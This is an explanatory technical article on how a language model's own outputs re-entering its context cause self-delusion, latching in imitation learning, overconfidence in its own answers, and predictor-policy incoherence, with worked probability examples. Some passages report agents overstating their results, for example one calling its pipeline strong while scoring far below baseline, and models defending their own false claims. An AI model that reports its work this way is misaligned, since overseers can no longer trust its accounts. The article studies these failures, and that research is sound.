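# Self-reference problems when a language model's own outputs enter its context

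## How a model's outputs become its inputs, and the puzzles this raises

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The model outputs only these probabilities, so to produce text, a program draws one token at random in proportion to them, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the result. This process is called autoregressive sampling. The text the model takes in at each step is its context, and from the second step onwards the context includes tokens the model itself generated.

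Self-reference problems are the difficulties this can cause. A predictor that treats its own output like any other text may mistake its guess for a fact. It may make a forecast come true by issuing it, and in some settings it cannot forecast the world properly without also forecasting itself. Decision theorists and computer scientists worked on versions of these puzzles for idealised agents before chatbots existed. People now run language models as agents, with contexts made up largely of the models' own words, so researchers can study some of these puzzles experimentally.

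### From a single token to an agent

Given the prompt "The capital of Australia is", a decent model might assign "Canberra" a probability of 0.95 and "Sydney" 0.03. In about one run in thirty, it will sample "Sydney" and then have to continue a sentence that says Sydney is the capital. The word enters the context as the same token it would have been if a user had typed it. Chat systems label each turn with its author, so information about authorship is often available, but a model may not use it.

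An agent runs the same loop with more things going into the context. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The model either answers the user or asks for a tool call, such as a command that prints a file. The surrounding program runs the command and queries the model again with the whole of the old prompt unchanged, followed by the model's reasoning, its request and the command's output. One user request can lead to hundreds of these rounds. Because a model can read only a limited number of tokens at once, Codex eventually compacts the conversation by replacing the long record with a short one. In an early version, the short one was a summary written by the model, so the agent continued from its own account of its earlier work instead of the record. An agent can also write a file and print it later, in which case its own words come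 back labelled as a tool's output.

### Why a model has to read what it wrote

It is natural to suspect the loop itself, on the grounds that a model which feeds on its own guesses must drift away from anything real. In that general form the suspicion is wrong, and the reason is the chain rule of probability. The probability of any sequence of tokens is a product of next-token probabilities, each one conditional on everything before it:

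$$P(x_1, x_2, \dots, x_n) = P(x_1)\,P(x_2 \mid x_1)\cdots P(x_n \mid x_1, \dots, x_{n-1})$$

If a model has the right conditional probabilities, drawing tokens one at a time, each conditioned on those before it, is the same as drawing a whole text from the distribution at once. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) point out in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* that this holds for any distribution over sequences.

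A small example shows how a model produces worse text if it ignores its own output. Someone has two bags of poker chips. In one, 70% of the chips are red and the rest blue; in the other, 70% are blue. She picks a bag by a coin toss, draws chips from it one at a time, putting each back, and writes down the colours. A model learns from a very large number of these records and then has to produce new ones. Its first token should be "red" with probability 0.5. If it is, the second should be "red" with probability 0.58 (the next part of this section shows where that number comes from). A record therefore starts with two reds with probability 0.5 × 0.58 = 0.29. This matches the real records, since half of 0.49 plus half of 0.09 is 0.29. If the model ignored its first token because it had generated that token itself, it would give two reds a probability of only 0.25. The gap is larger over ten chips,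 where about 1.4% of real records are all red, against 0.1% of the records from a model that ignores its own output.

All this depends on the conditional probabilities being right, and in practice they are slightly off. Bachmann and Nagarajan give the simplest form of the usual objection. If every token has a 0.01 chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one wrong token in 200 is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 0.87. This is a real problem for long outputs, but it isn't self-referential, because the formula gives only the chance that an error occurs and doesn't measure whether one error makes the next more likely. A wrapper that checks each step and backtracks could in principle correct such a model's errors.

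Developers train language models by teacher forcing, in which the model predicts each token of a document from the true earlier tokens, never from its own predictions. Bachmann and Nagarajan show that on tasks that require looking ahead, training this way can fail to produce an accurate next-token predictor in the first place. This failure to learn would occur even if the model's outputs never entered its context.

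### What a context is evidence of

The 0.58 comes from an inference about which bag is in use. Before any chip appears, each bag has probability one half. After one red chip, Bayes' rule gives the mostly red bag

$$P(\text{red bag} \mid \text{red}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.7}{0.5 \times 0.7 + 0.5 \times 0.3} = 0.7$$

and the next chip is red with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. After three reds in a row the mostly red bag is at about 0.93. The bag is a latent variable, a fact that never appears in the text but shapes all of it. Ordinary text is full of these: what language it is in, whether the author knows any chemistry, whether the story is going to end badly.

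Language models adapt to examples in their context with no change to their weights, an ability known as in-context learning, and one influential account treats it as just this sort of inference. Xie and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, argued that a model pretrained on text from a mixture of hidden sources comes to infer, implicitly, which source it is reading. *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (2023) writes the prediction as an average over latent concepts *c*, each weighted by its probability given the context *x*:

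$$p(y \mid x) = \int p(y \mid c)\, p(c \mid x)\, dc$$

With two bags, the integral is the two-term sum that gave 0.58. The same paper says the model may instead do something cruder, which is to pick the single likeliest concept and predict from that alone. After one red chip, such a model would put the probability of another red at 0.7.

Real models seem to fit this picture roughly. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) showed small open models sequences of flips from a biased coin and compared their predictions with the exact answer. All the models initially favoured heads, and those without instruction training still gave heads a probability of roughly 60 to 80% when the prompt stated a different bias. Example flips worked better than stating the bias; three already improved the match a good deal, though a hundred did not quite close the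 gap. When the bias switched halfway through a run, some models' estimates almost perfectly matched a Bayesian update that gradually gives older flips less weight.

Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, ran a similar test on seven open models, none of them near the present frontier, and gave the models one flip per conversational turn. The estimates moved in the right direction but by the wrong amount. Small models stayed too close to the middle, while larger ones often moved too far towards certainty. So "the model does Bayesian inference on its context" is only a decent approximation, and the cases that rely on it need to allow for some error.

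The approximation is still good enough to raise the main difficulty. Suppose the only chip in the context is one that the model sampled. If the job is to write a plausible record, raising the probability of the mostly red bag from 0.5 to 0.7 is correct by the chain rule. But if somebody wants to bet on an actual bag on the table, the increase is unjustified, because nobody drew that chip from the bag. The arithmetic is the same in both cases. They differ in how the word "red" got into the context, which the chain rule does not take into account.

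### Agents inside the world they predict

The relevant theory began with agents in general. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) introduces it through two characters. Alexei is playing a video game, pressing buttons and watching the screen. He can hold in his head every game he might be playing, and he never has to think about himself because he isn't in the game. Emmy is playing real life, which contains her, and embedded agency is the study of agents in her position. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideally rational agent, describes an agent in Alexei's position. It considers every computable environment but is not itself computable, so it cannot be part of any environment it considers.

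Much of that study is about trust between an agent and its successors, which matters little here. Three features of Emmy's position matter for prediction.

One is that her beliefs are part of the world they describe. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone mapping the final route of a road that is still under construction, when the builders will see the map and build so as to prove it wrong. No map is accurate. (With builders who follow whatever the map shows, every map is.)

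She is also smaller than her world, and a complete model of it would have to include a complete model of her. This undermines Bayesian learning, because many of its guarantees assume that the truth was among the hypotheses from the start, which game theorists call a grain of truth. Without it, a Bayesian still predicts nearly as well as the best available hypothesis, but may estimate latent variables badly, and on the account above, in-context learning is about estimating latent variables.

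Finally, Emmy can predict her own actions, and this can spoil her reasoning about the alternatives. Suppose an agent choosing between a $5 bill and a $10 bill is certain that it will take the five. Calculating the expected value of taking the ten by ordinary conditional probability then requires dividing by the probability of taking the ten, which is zero. The agent can then knowingly take the five without a usable estimate of what the ten would have brought.

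When a model reads its own text, these features raise the questions that run through the cases in this report: whether a predictor's own outputs are evidence, and if so, of what; whether a prediction can bring itself about; and whether a predictor has to include itself among its hypotheses. The parallel is only approximate. A language model samples its tokens, so it is rarely certain of its next action, and the division by zero seldom arises in its literal form. But a language model's forecasts and actions are more closely linked than Emmy's, since its forecast and its choice of the next token come from the same set of numbers.

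### Does a text predictor ever meet these questions?

Arguably, a language model's outputs don't become its inputs during pretraining. Byrnes (2019), in *Self-Supervised Learning and Manipulative Predictions*, observes that the model trains on documents downloaded beforehand, in a fixed order, whatever it guesses about them. He reserves the term "interactive environment" for settings where a system's inputs depend on its earlier outputs or internal states, which excludes pretraining. The pseudonymous researcher janus (2023), in *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, calls such training consequence-blind. A model may well do some computation early in a text that is only useful later. But it gains nothing by choosing an early token that would make later ones easier to predict, because in training the later tokens follow the true early token, not the model's guess.

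Caspar Oesterheld gives an example in a comment under janus's post. Suppose that in the training data, a first digit of 0 is always followed by another 0, while a first digit of 1 is followed by something complicated. A model that tried to make its later predictions easier would predict 0 as the first digit too often, but training does not encourage this. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), a study of how people might safely use powerful predictors, assumes that the predictor makes each output the best prediction it can and does not use early outputs to simplify later ones.

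The opposing view is that the trouble starts when someone uses the predictor to act. In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) grant that passive prediction works under very broad conditions. But they argue that one cannot, in general, take a model of an expert's recorded behaviour and have it act by sampling what the expert would do next. The model should update differently on text it generated than on text from outside, and if it mixes the two, it ends up treating its own guesses as evidence. They propose treating the model's actions as interventions, which carry information only about their effects.

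In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) start from a similar setup, an agent that predicts its own actions along with its observations, which they offer as an idealised version of today's agents built on language models. But they reach nearly the opposite conclusion, that an agent's own choice is legitimate evidence about what similar agents, such as other copies of the same model, will do. So people who agree that an acting model faces these puzzles still disagree about whether learning from its own actions is a mistake.

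The spectator view seems right about pretraining, but it doesn't extend to sampling, which counts as an interactive environment by Byrnes's definition because each new input contains the last output. Its premise also fails in the later stages of training. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas et al., 2024) notes that the methods that turn a raw predictor into a helpful assistant rely heavily on training it further on its own outputs. janus also accepts that consequence-blindness partly breaks down once models learn from text that models wrote.

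### Telling self-reference from ordinary failure

A model can fail in many ways when a long context is full of its own text, and most of these failures can be explained without philosophy. Each case therefore needs a two-part test: would the failure remain if someone else had written the same text, and would it also occur in a perfect learner, a predictor whose probabilities exactly match its training data?

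Suppose a model adding a column of figures gets a subtotal wrong, and therefore the total. Self-reference doesn't explain this error, because the same wrong subtotal written by a colleague would have led to the same wrong total, and a perfect learner of correct sums would not have made the mistake. The bet on the bag of chips differs in both respects. The error there depends on who wrote "red", since a probability of 0.7 would have been right if a person had drawn a red chip and written the word. A perfect learner of the records would also make the error, because 0.7 is exactly the probability it would learn from them. Douglas and colleagues argue that failures of this kind are real and that a larger model trained on more of the same data would still have them. They think training on the model's own outputs can remove these failures, and often does.

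Both parts are hard to carry out. Researchers more often remove a text than change its author, and these are different experiments. Samanta and colleagues, for example, found that models which took part in a conversation about a user's quarrel sided with the user more than models which only read the same evidence. This shows that taking part matters, but testing whether authorship matters would require giving a model the same replies under another name. The perfect learner exists only in problems small enough to solve exactly. With a real model, the nearest substitute is to check whether the failure shrinks as models improve. This is weaker evidence, because better models differ from worse ones in many other ways.

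## Guessing a hidden fact and then believing the guess

Two boxes sit on a table, one with a prize inside and the other with a frog. An expert who knows which is which opens the box with the prize. After many rounds, with the prize equally often in either box, the record contains only two kinds of entry: "opened box 1, found the prize" and "opened box 2, found the prize". The record doesn't include what the expert knew beforehand, and it has no rounds in which the expert found the frog.

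Ortega and colleagues use this prize-or-frog problem to isolate self-delusion, the error of treating one's own guess as evidence about a hidden fact that the guess did not depend on. Suppose a model has learned the record perfectly. When it watches the expert, it gives each box a probability of 1/2 before the expert moves, and once the expert opens box 1, it correctly predicts the prize with certainty. Now suppose the model chooses in the expert's place, samples "box 1" from the same even forecast and appends it to the context. The context is identical to the one in which the expert chose box 1, so the model again predicts the prize with certainty, but now it will be wrong in half of all rounds.

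### Two ways to update on an action

Write θ for the box that holds the prize, *a* for the box opened and *o* for what comes out. In the causal graph, an arrow runs from θ to *a*, because the expert's knowledge determines the choice. Arrows also run from both θ and *a* to *o*. An observed choice therefore bears on the outcome in two ways. It determines which box is open, and it also reveals what the expert knew. Conditioning on the choice uses both:

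$$P(\text{prize} \mid a{=}1) = \sum_\theta P(\text{prize} \mid \theta, a{=}1)\,P(\theta \mid a{=}1) = 1 \times 1 + 0 \times 0 = 1$$

When the model chooses, the prize's location doesn't influence the choice, so the arrow from θ to *a* no longer applies. The do-operator, from causal inference, expresses this. To calculate with do(*a*), one deletes every arrow into *a* and sets *a* to the chosen value. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference between observing a value and setting it with a lawn sprinkler that a farmer runs more in some seasons than in others. The pavement gets slippery whoever turns the sprinkler on, but seeing it on is evidence about the season only if you didn't switch it on yourself.

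With the arrow gone, the probability of each θ stays where it was before the choice:

$$P(\text{prize} \mid do(a{=}1)) = \sum_\theta P(\text{prize} \mid \theta, a{=}1)\,P(\theta) = 1 \times \tfrac12 + 0 \times \tfrac12 = \tfrac12$$

The general formulas for what to believe about θ after both an action and an outcome are, side by side,

$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a) \qquad\qquad P(\theta \mid do(a), o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

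The two formulas differ only in the factor P(*a* | θ), the probability that an expert who knew θ would have acted this way. Conditioning counts it as evidence and intervening drops it. Both keep P(*o* | θ, *a*), so an agent that intervenes can still learn from the effects of its actions, but not from the fact that it took them. (Whether an agent should also ignore its own choices as evidence about copies of itself is a separate dispute about ideal agents that model themselves.) If the model opens box 1 and a frog jumps out, the conditioning formula breaks down, giving zero for both values of θ, because no expert ever found a frog.

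Applying the do-operator requires knowing which way the causal arrows point. Suppose a stagehand fills the boxes after the choice and always puts the prize in the chosen box. The record would look the same, but the model's choice would now determine where the prize is, so a probability of 1 for that box would be correct.

### When the error appears and when it vanishes

As with the bags of poker chips, the model makes no mistake if it only has to write new records. The error appears only when something other than the model, here the box, supplies the next piece of text and the model has to predict it or act on it.

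The error also disappears if the context contains the hidden fact. If a note on the table reads "prize in box 2", the choice of box gives no further information about where the prize is, so conditioning on the choice and intervening on it give the same forecast. Ortega and colleagues point out that many tasks come close to this without a note, because the observations are rich enough to identify the situation. For example, a coding agent can often find out which function is broken by running the tests. Delusions should be worst where the people behind the training data knew something they never wrote down, and where feedback from the world is weak.

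### Repeated choices

With a single choice, the delusion makes only the model's forecast wrong, since the model picks each box half the time with or without it. With repeated choices, the delusion also affects what the model does. Ortega and colleagues simulated a five-armed bandit, a slot machine with five levers. The best arm pays out with probability 0.75 and each of the others with probability 0.25. Their expert knows which arm is best and pulls it 60% of the time, and pulls each of the others 10% of the time. The imitator knows all these numbers but not which arm is best.

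They ran the imitator six times for twenty rounds each, with three runs conditioning on its own past pulls and three intervening on them. In one conditioning run, it pulled arm 3, then arm 4, then arm 3 for the remaining eighteen rounds, and won five times. In another it mostly pulled a different wrong arm, and in the third it found the best one. In all three intervening runs, it tried more arms early on and ended up mostly pulling the best one. Six short runs are only a demonstration, but simple arithmetic explains the results.

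If a pull of arm 3 counts as an expert's choice, it multiplies the odds that arm 3 is the best arm, relative to any other arm, by 0.6/0.1 = 6. If the pull then loses, those odds fall by a factor of 3, because the best arm loses a quarter of the time and the others lose three quarters of the time. A losing pull therefore doubles the odds that arm 3 is the best. After five straight losses on arm 3, a model that conditions on its own pulls gives a probability of 0.89 that arm 3 is the best, while a model that treats them as interventions gives about 0.001.

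The corrected policy chooses each action from the distribution

$$P(a_{t+1} \mid do(a_1), \dots, do(a_t), o_1, \dots, o_t)$$

An equivalent procedure is to draw one value of θ at random from the current posterior and then do what the expert would do if that value were true. This is Thompson sampling, a well-known way to balance trying new options against using what already seems to work. The agent updates the posterior only on the payoff, then draws a new value of θ in the next round. An agent that also conditions on its own pull treats it as evidence of what an expert would do, so it will probably make the same guess again.

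In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) tested a version of this bandit in a range of settings, with 2,000 steps per trial. In some settings the conditioning imitator eventually matched the expert. A slight change in how often the expert erred, or in how noisy the feedback was, could instead make it repeat its first, random choice indefinitely, a behaviour the researchers call latching. It was then right one time in five. The intervening imitator matched the expert in every setting where the feedback carried any information.

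By the same arithmetic, the imitator keeps pulling a wrong arm roughly as long as each pull adds more evidence for that arm, on average, than the feedback adds against it. If each of the expert's choices multiplies the odds by 6, the feedback has to be right slightly more than 90% of the time to correct a wrong guess. This also explains the odd finding that imitation by conditioning works in more settings when the expert is sloppier. A sloppier expert's choices are weaker evidence, so the imitator is misled less when it mistakenly treats its own choices as evidence.

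Latching also occurs outside toy problems. Swamy and colleagues cite several self-driving car projects in which engineers gave an imitation-trained controller a history of its past actions to make up for things it couldn't observe. The resulting controllers repeated their last steering or braking command. In the researchers' own tests on simulated control tasks, access to history made ordinary imitation worse but helped learners that had practised in the environment.

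### The training remedy and what it requires

A network trained to continue sequences has no do-operator, so it has to learn any correction. Ortega and colleagues propose different training signals for observations and actions. For observations they use a factual signal, in which the model predicts the next observation and its loss is −log P(*o*) for the observation *o* that actually occurs.

For actions, the training signal is counterfactual. The model predicts the expert's action, samples an action from that prediction, and carries it out. The expert, who can see θ, then reveals what they would have done in the same position, and the model's loss is −log of the probability it had given to that action. The trainer then discards the expert's answer, and the episode continues from the model's own action.

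In the prize-or-frog problem, a model under this regime opens the wrong box and finds the frog in half of its training episodes. "Opened box 1" now precedes a prize only half the time, so a perfect learner will predict a prize with probability 1/2. The general proof uses the same fact. The actions in these training contexts came from a model that could not see θ, so they carry no information about θ beyond what the observations give. The trained network still conditions on its own actions, but this no longer does harm.

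Counterfactual teaching requires an expert who knows the hidden fact and is available in every situation the learner gets into. Stored demonstrations aren't enough. If the recorded expert opened box 2 and the model samples box 1, the rest of the record shows the consequences of opening box 2. Splicing in another record that starts with box 1 doesn't help, because it comes from an expert who knew the prize was in box 1. This would be true even if the dataset contained every possible sequence, and Ortega and colleagues leave learning from stored demonstrations as an open problem. Swamy and colleagues equate counterfactual teaching with an older imitation algorithm that also queries an expert, and prove that practice in the environment can replace the live expert under suitable conditions. Retraining a model on its own actions works on a similar principle.

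The remedy also doesn't stop the model from guessing, even with access to an expert. It only corrects what the model concludes from a guess. An expert who already knows where the prize is never peeks into a box first, so a model that imitates a mixture of such experts never peeks either, even when peeking carries no penalty.

Developers of language models now use a similarly structured training method that has no human expert. *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) describes this method, called on-policy self-distillation. A model writes an attempt at a problem, and the same model, given privileged information such as a reference solution, supplies target probabilities for every token of that attempt. The better-informed copy acts as the expert, but the attempt continues with the student's own tokens. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026)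 proves that, under one common form of the training loss, the best possible student matches the teacher's predictions averaged over whatever the student can't see, which is the behaviour counterfactual teaching aims for.

In practice, however, this kind of training can encourage the student to make confident predictions without the information that would support them, a failure that *DAPD* (2026) calls the privilege illusion. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of the method, recommends privileged information that the student could reconstruct from what it will see in use, which is nearly the same condition under which self-delusion disappears.

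### The guessed author

Douglas and colleagues give a language example of the problem in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*. Someone asks a model about a research paper. The model is uncertain who wrote it and happens to sample "Maxwell". The context then contains a statement that Maxwell is the author, and the model may go on to treat this as known. The people whose writing the model learned from would mostly have had the title page in front of them when they named an author, so a name in their text is good evidence of who wrote the paper. The title page corresponds to θ, and those people correspond to the expert.

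*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models guess because training and evaluation reward guessing over admitting uncertainty, much as an exam does. This problem is separate from self-delusion, in which the model becomes confident in a guess after it enters the context. An invented name would be a mistake even if the model never read it back.

Ortega and colleagues write out the correct update for a short exchange in which a user supplies the first and third words and the model supplies the second:

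$$P(\theta \mid x_1, do(x_2), x_3) \propto P(\theta)\,P(x_1 \mid \theta)\,P(x_3 \mid \theta, x_1, x_2)$$

The factor P(*x*₂ | θ, *x*₁), the probability that a knowledgeable writer would have produced the model's word, is missing. The word still appears in the last factor because the user's reply depends on it. If the user answers "No, it was Faraday", the evidence is so strong that how the model treats its own guess hardly matters. But if the user asks for more about the author, the reply carries little information about the name, and the guess can determine what the model believes.

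An agent has more opportunities to go wrong. Suppose it searches a library catalogue for Maxwell's papers and finds none with the right title. It should drop the name, but if it has treated its guess as a statement from someone who knows, it may conclude that the catalogue is incomplete.

The guessed author is a real case of self-reference by the two-part test, because the confidence would be justified if someone with the title page had written the name, and a perfect learner of ordinary text would show the same confidence. It is less clear whether today's assistants make this error, since they are no longer pure text predictors and usually have labels marking which turns are theirs. Ortega and colleagues advise treating a token and its intervened version as two different symbols, which increases the possible histories of three binary tokens from eight to 64. A chat label works somewhat like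 the second symbol, but the model still has to learn what the label implies about evidence.

### Evidence from real models

In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) gave an early hint of this problem. They wrote questions that ChatGPT and GPT-4 often answered wrongly and then justified with further false claims. When asked separately, ChatGPT identified 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 identified 87%. So the models often had the information to reject a claim they had just made to defend an earlier answer. The prize-or-frog problem is somewhat different because the model has no other information to go on.

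*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) tracked such guesses through long factual answers. In Qwen3 models, a claim was more likely to be unsupported if it followed another unsupported claim, by a factor of 1.08 in the smallest model and 1.71 at eight billion parameters. The model's uncertainty about the next token jumped at the start of a fabrication and halved within one token, while its disagreement with a stronger model took three to five tokens to halve. The model may be treating its guess as fact, but there are other possible explanations. A model working normally also becomes more certain once it has written the first half of a name, and some topics produce runs of errors because the model knows little about them. Chakrabarti reduced the second problem by analyzing only answers that mixed supported and unsupported claims.

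The evidence from coding agents is weaker than it first appears. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had agents estimate whether a finished patch would pass its tests, a prediction about the outside world. Agents built on GPT-5.2-Codex gave the same model's patches a 73% chance of passing on average, but only 35% passed. Agents built on Gemini 3 Pro averaged 99% before any patch existed, and the models were also overconfident about patches from other companies' models. Reading their own work can't explain the overconfidence in either of those cases. Confidence also tended to fall during a task. With Claude Opus 4.5, it went from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters.

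The same caution applies to an anecdote in *ResearchGym* (2026), a test of agents on machine-learning research. One agent said its pipeline was in a "strong state" when it was scoring about 17 against a baseline of 3,395. It made such statements after changing code or launching a job, before checking the results. The agent may have treated its own code change as if an expert had written it, or it may just have learned to sound upbeat.

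Two experiments test this more directly. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025), Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues asked models which of two latitudes was right for a city, then asked again with the first answer either visible or replaced by "xx". In most trials, they also gave the model advice attributed to a fictitious second model. They mainly tested Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google. The table gives the share of trials in which Gemma changed its answer, averaged over the kinds of advice.

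| Answer in the context | Visible | Hidden |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 13.1% | 32.5% |
| The model's own, with all the relevant facts in the prompt | 17.2% | 33.2% |
| Attributed to another model of similar size | 33.2% | 31.3% |

Sampling twice causes some switching by itself, so confidence is the cleaner measure. When the advice was blank and the first answer was hidden, the model's confidence was almost exactly what an ideal Bayesian would have had. When the first answer was visible, its confidence was too high by 0.21, although it had learned nothing new. Plain copying doesn't explain this, because the model usually changed the answer when it was wrong. In a variant that asked which of two numbers is even, the model changed the answer in 74.5% of trials when the researchers had replaced its answer with the wrong one, and in 8.8% when they hadn't.

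The last row of the table is the most informative because it comes close to changing the author while keeping the text the same. A model that didn't notice who wrote the answer would have given it the same weight under either name, but Gemma gave weight only to the answer it took to be its own. This is roughly the reverse of what it should have done, since a second model's opinion is at least some evidence about a city's latitude.

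Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, found the same bias in newer and larger models. They placed each of the four options from multiple-choice questions in either the model's turn or the user's, then asked the model how likely that option was to be correct. Across six open models of up to 70 billion parameters, confidence was an average of 16 to 27 percentage points higher when the option was in the model's turn, depending on how they asked. For GPT-5.2, the gap was 8 to 22 points. The comparison is imperfect because at least one version of the question used "your answer" in one case and "the answer" in the other.

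The researchers suggest that a model assumes it must have been confident in an answer, or it would have given a different one. The factor P(*a* | θ) produces the same kind of inference, from an action back to its cause. The model's inference was invalid in this experiment because the experimenters had written all four answers into its turn. Kumaran and colleagues similarly suggest that the model treats the visible answer as a stand-in for the evidence behind it. Neither experiment shows where the habit comes from. Ortega attributes it to learning from people who knew things, but training an assistant to be consistent over a conversation could plausibly produce it too.

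Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that simply showing the model its own answer as if the user had written it reduced the error. This cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy by 10 to 26 percentage points. The models did better with the answer's true source hidden, even though in theory a model needs that information to discount its own words.

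## Misjudging one's own later choices in a card game

In the prize-or-frog problem, the model is wrong about a fact that already held before it acted. A model can make a similar mistake about its own later actions, choosing what to do now as if it will later act like the average agent in the training data. Douglas and colleagues call this predictor-policy incoherence in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* and illustrate it with a game small enough to solve by hand.

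A player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Choosing three diamonds gives a reward of 1. If the first card is a heart, the reward is 1 with probability 1/2, whatever the player chooses afterwards. If the first card is a diamond and at least one later card is a heart, the reward is 0. The best strategy is to choose three diamonds, which always earns 1.

Suppose a model is trained on records of players who pick every card at random. Each record starts with a marker for a win or a loss. To make the model play well, someone sets the marker to "win" and lets the model continue the record. Decision Transformers, sequence models trained on recorded behaviour labelled with its results, work roughly this way.

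### Why the model avoids the winning opening

A random player who opens with a diamond wins only if the next two cards are also diamonds, which happens a quarter of the time. One who opens with a heart wins half the time. Among winners, the share who opened with a diamond is therefore

$$P(\diamondsuit \mid \text{win}) = \frac{\tfrac12 \times \tfrac14}{\tfrac12 \times \tfrac14 + \tfrac12 \times \tfrac12} = \frac13$$

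So the model opens with a heart two thirds of the time. When it opens with a diamond, it plays the rest perfectly, because every winning record that starts with a diamond continues with two more. Its chance of winning after opening with a diamond is therefore 1, but it chooses its opening as if that chance were 1/4. Overall, it wins two thirds of its games when it could win all of them.

The confounder is the model's guess about which player it is. Random play is equivalent to an equal mix of eight types of player, each with a fixed plan for all three cards. Four of these types open with a diamond, and three of those four lose. An opening diamond is therefore good evidence that a player from the records will lose, but not that the model will, because the model will pick its later cards, like the first, from winning records.

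Adding skilled players to the data helps only gradually. If one player in nine always played three diamonds and the rest played at random, the model would still open with a heart half the time. The problem would disappear if the context could identify the skilled players, and Douglas and colleagues expect it to be worst on tasks where this is impossible.

This failure meets both parts of the test for self-reference. A forecast of 1/4 would be right if a random player were going to pick the last two cards, and a model that had learned the records perfectly would make the same mistake. Unlike self-delusion, this failure can occur before the model has read any of its own output. The model makes its worst choice on the first card, when the context contains only the marker.

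### Retraining on the model's own wins

The remedy is to let the model play and then train it on its own games. Write π for a policy (a rule giving the probability of each action *a* in each situation *s*) and *R* = 1 for a win. The goal-conditioning operator turns one policy into another:

$$\mathcal{G}(\pi)(a \mid s) = p_\pi(a \mid s, R{=}1) = \pi(a \mid s)\,\frac{p_\pi(R{=}1 \mid s, a)}{p_\pi(R{=}1 \mid s)}$$

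In practice, this means having the model play many games, discarding the losses, and training it on the rest. The right-hand side follows from Bayes' rule and shows that an action gains probability if it leads to a win more often than the current policy does on average.

Starting from random play, repeated use of the operator gives these policies:

| Times applied | Chance of an opening diamond | Chance of winning after a diamond | Overall chance of winning |
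|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (random play) | 1/2 | 1/4 | 3/8 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1 | 3/4 |
| 3 | 2/3 | 1 | 5/6 |
| 4 | 4/5 | 1 | 9/10 |
| 5 | 8/9 | 1 | 17/18 |

The row for a single application shows the model from the previous subsection. Conditioning on a win made its opening worse than random, but its later card choices improved so much that it still wins more often. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proves more generally that this operator, which he calls success conditioning, never lowers the success rate.

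After that, the odds of an opening diamond double every round, from 1:2 to 1:1, 2:1, 4:1 and 8:1, because a diamond now wins twice as often as a heart.

In this game, a single round of retraining removes all of the model's mistake about itself. An opening diamond always leads to a win in the model's own games, so a model trained on them forecasts this correctly. It still opens with a diamond only half the time, because conditioning on a win makes it choose each action as often as that action appears among wins, instead of picking the best one. Later rounds gradually reduce this hedging. A planner with the corrected forecast would play the diamond without needing those rounds.

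Douglas and colleagues measure incoherence by how much conditioning on a win would still change the policy, adding up the change over all situations:

$$\kappa(\pi) = \sum_s D_{KL}\big(\mathcal{G}(\pi)(a \mid s)\,\|\,\pi(a \mid s)\big)$$

Here *D*<sub>KL</sub> is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. If we leave out positions from which nobody can win, κ is 1.44 for the random players and 0.06 after one application. Almost all of the drop comes from the second and third cards. The opening contributes about 0.06 both times, although the forecast behind it goes from badly wrong to exactly right in the next round of training. κ therefore reflects both the mistaken forecast and the hedging, so a change in it can be hard to interpret.

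### The convergence theorem

Douglas and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, repeatedly applying the operator makes the policies converge to an optimal one and κ go to zero. They assume that the game has a fixed length, a fixed starting point, and finitely many situations and actions. The only reward is a win or a loss at the end, and the probability of winning depends on the final situation and action. They also assume that the first policy gives every action a nonzero probability in every situation, and that each round conditions exactly, as if from unlimited data.

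The proof works backwards from the last move. With one move left, the odds between two actions *a* and *b* after *k* rounds are

$$\frac{\pi_k(a)}{\pi_k(b)} = \frac{\pi_0(a)}{\pi_0(b)}\left(\frac{p(R{=}1 \mid a)}{p(R{=}1 \mid b)}\right)^{k}$$

so any action that wins less often than the best one dies out. Once the later moves have settled, the chance of winning after each earlier move settles too, and the same argument applies one move further back.

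Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021) had already proved convergence for a method that makes an equivalent update, in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum*. Brun and Sun (2026) later worked out how many rounds convergence takes, in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*. When there is only one choice to make, the number depends on the ratio between the best payoff and the second best. That ratio is 2 for the opening card once the later cards are right, so the odds double.

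Convergence can be far slower when the options have similar payoffs. Russo considers two slot-machine arms that succeed with probability 0.495 and 0.505. Starting from even odds, one round raises the success rate from 0.5 to 0.50005, which is 1% of the possible gain. By the formula above, the policy takes 110 rounds to reach a 90% chance of picking the better arm, while someone who knew the payoffs could switch to it immediately.

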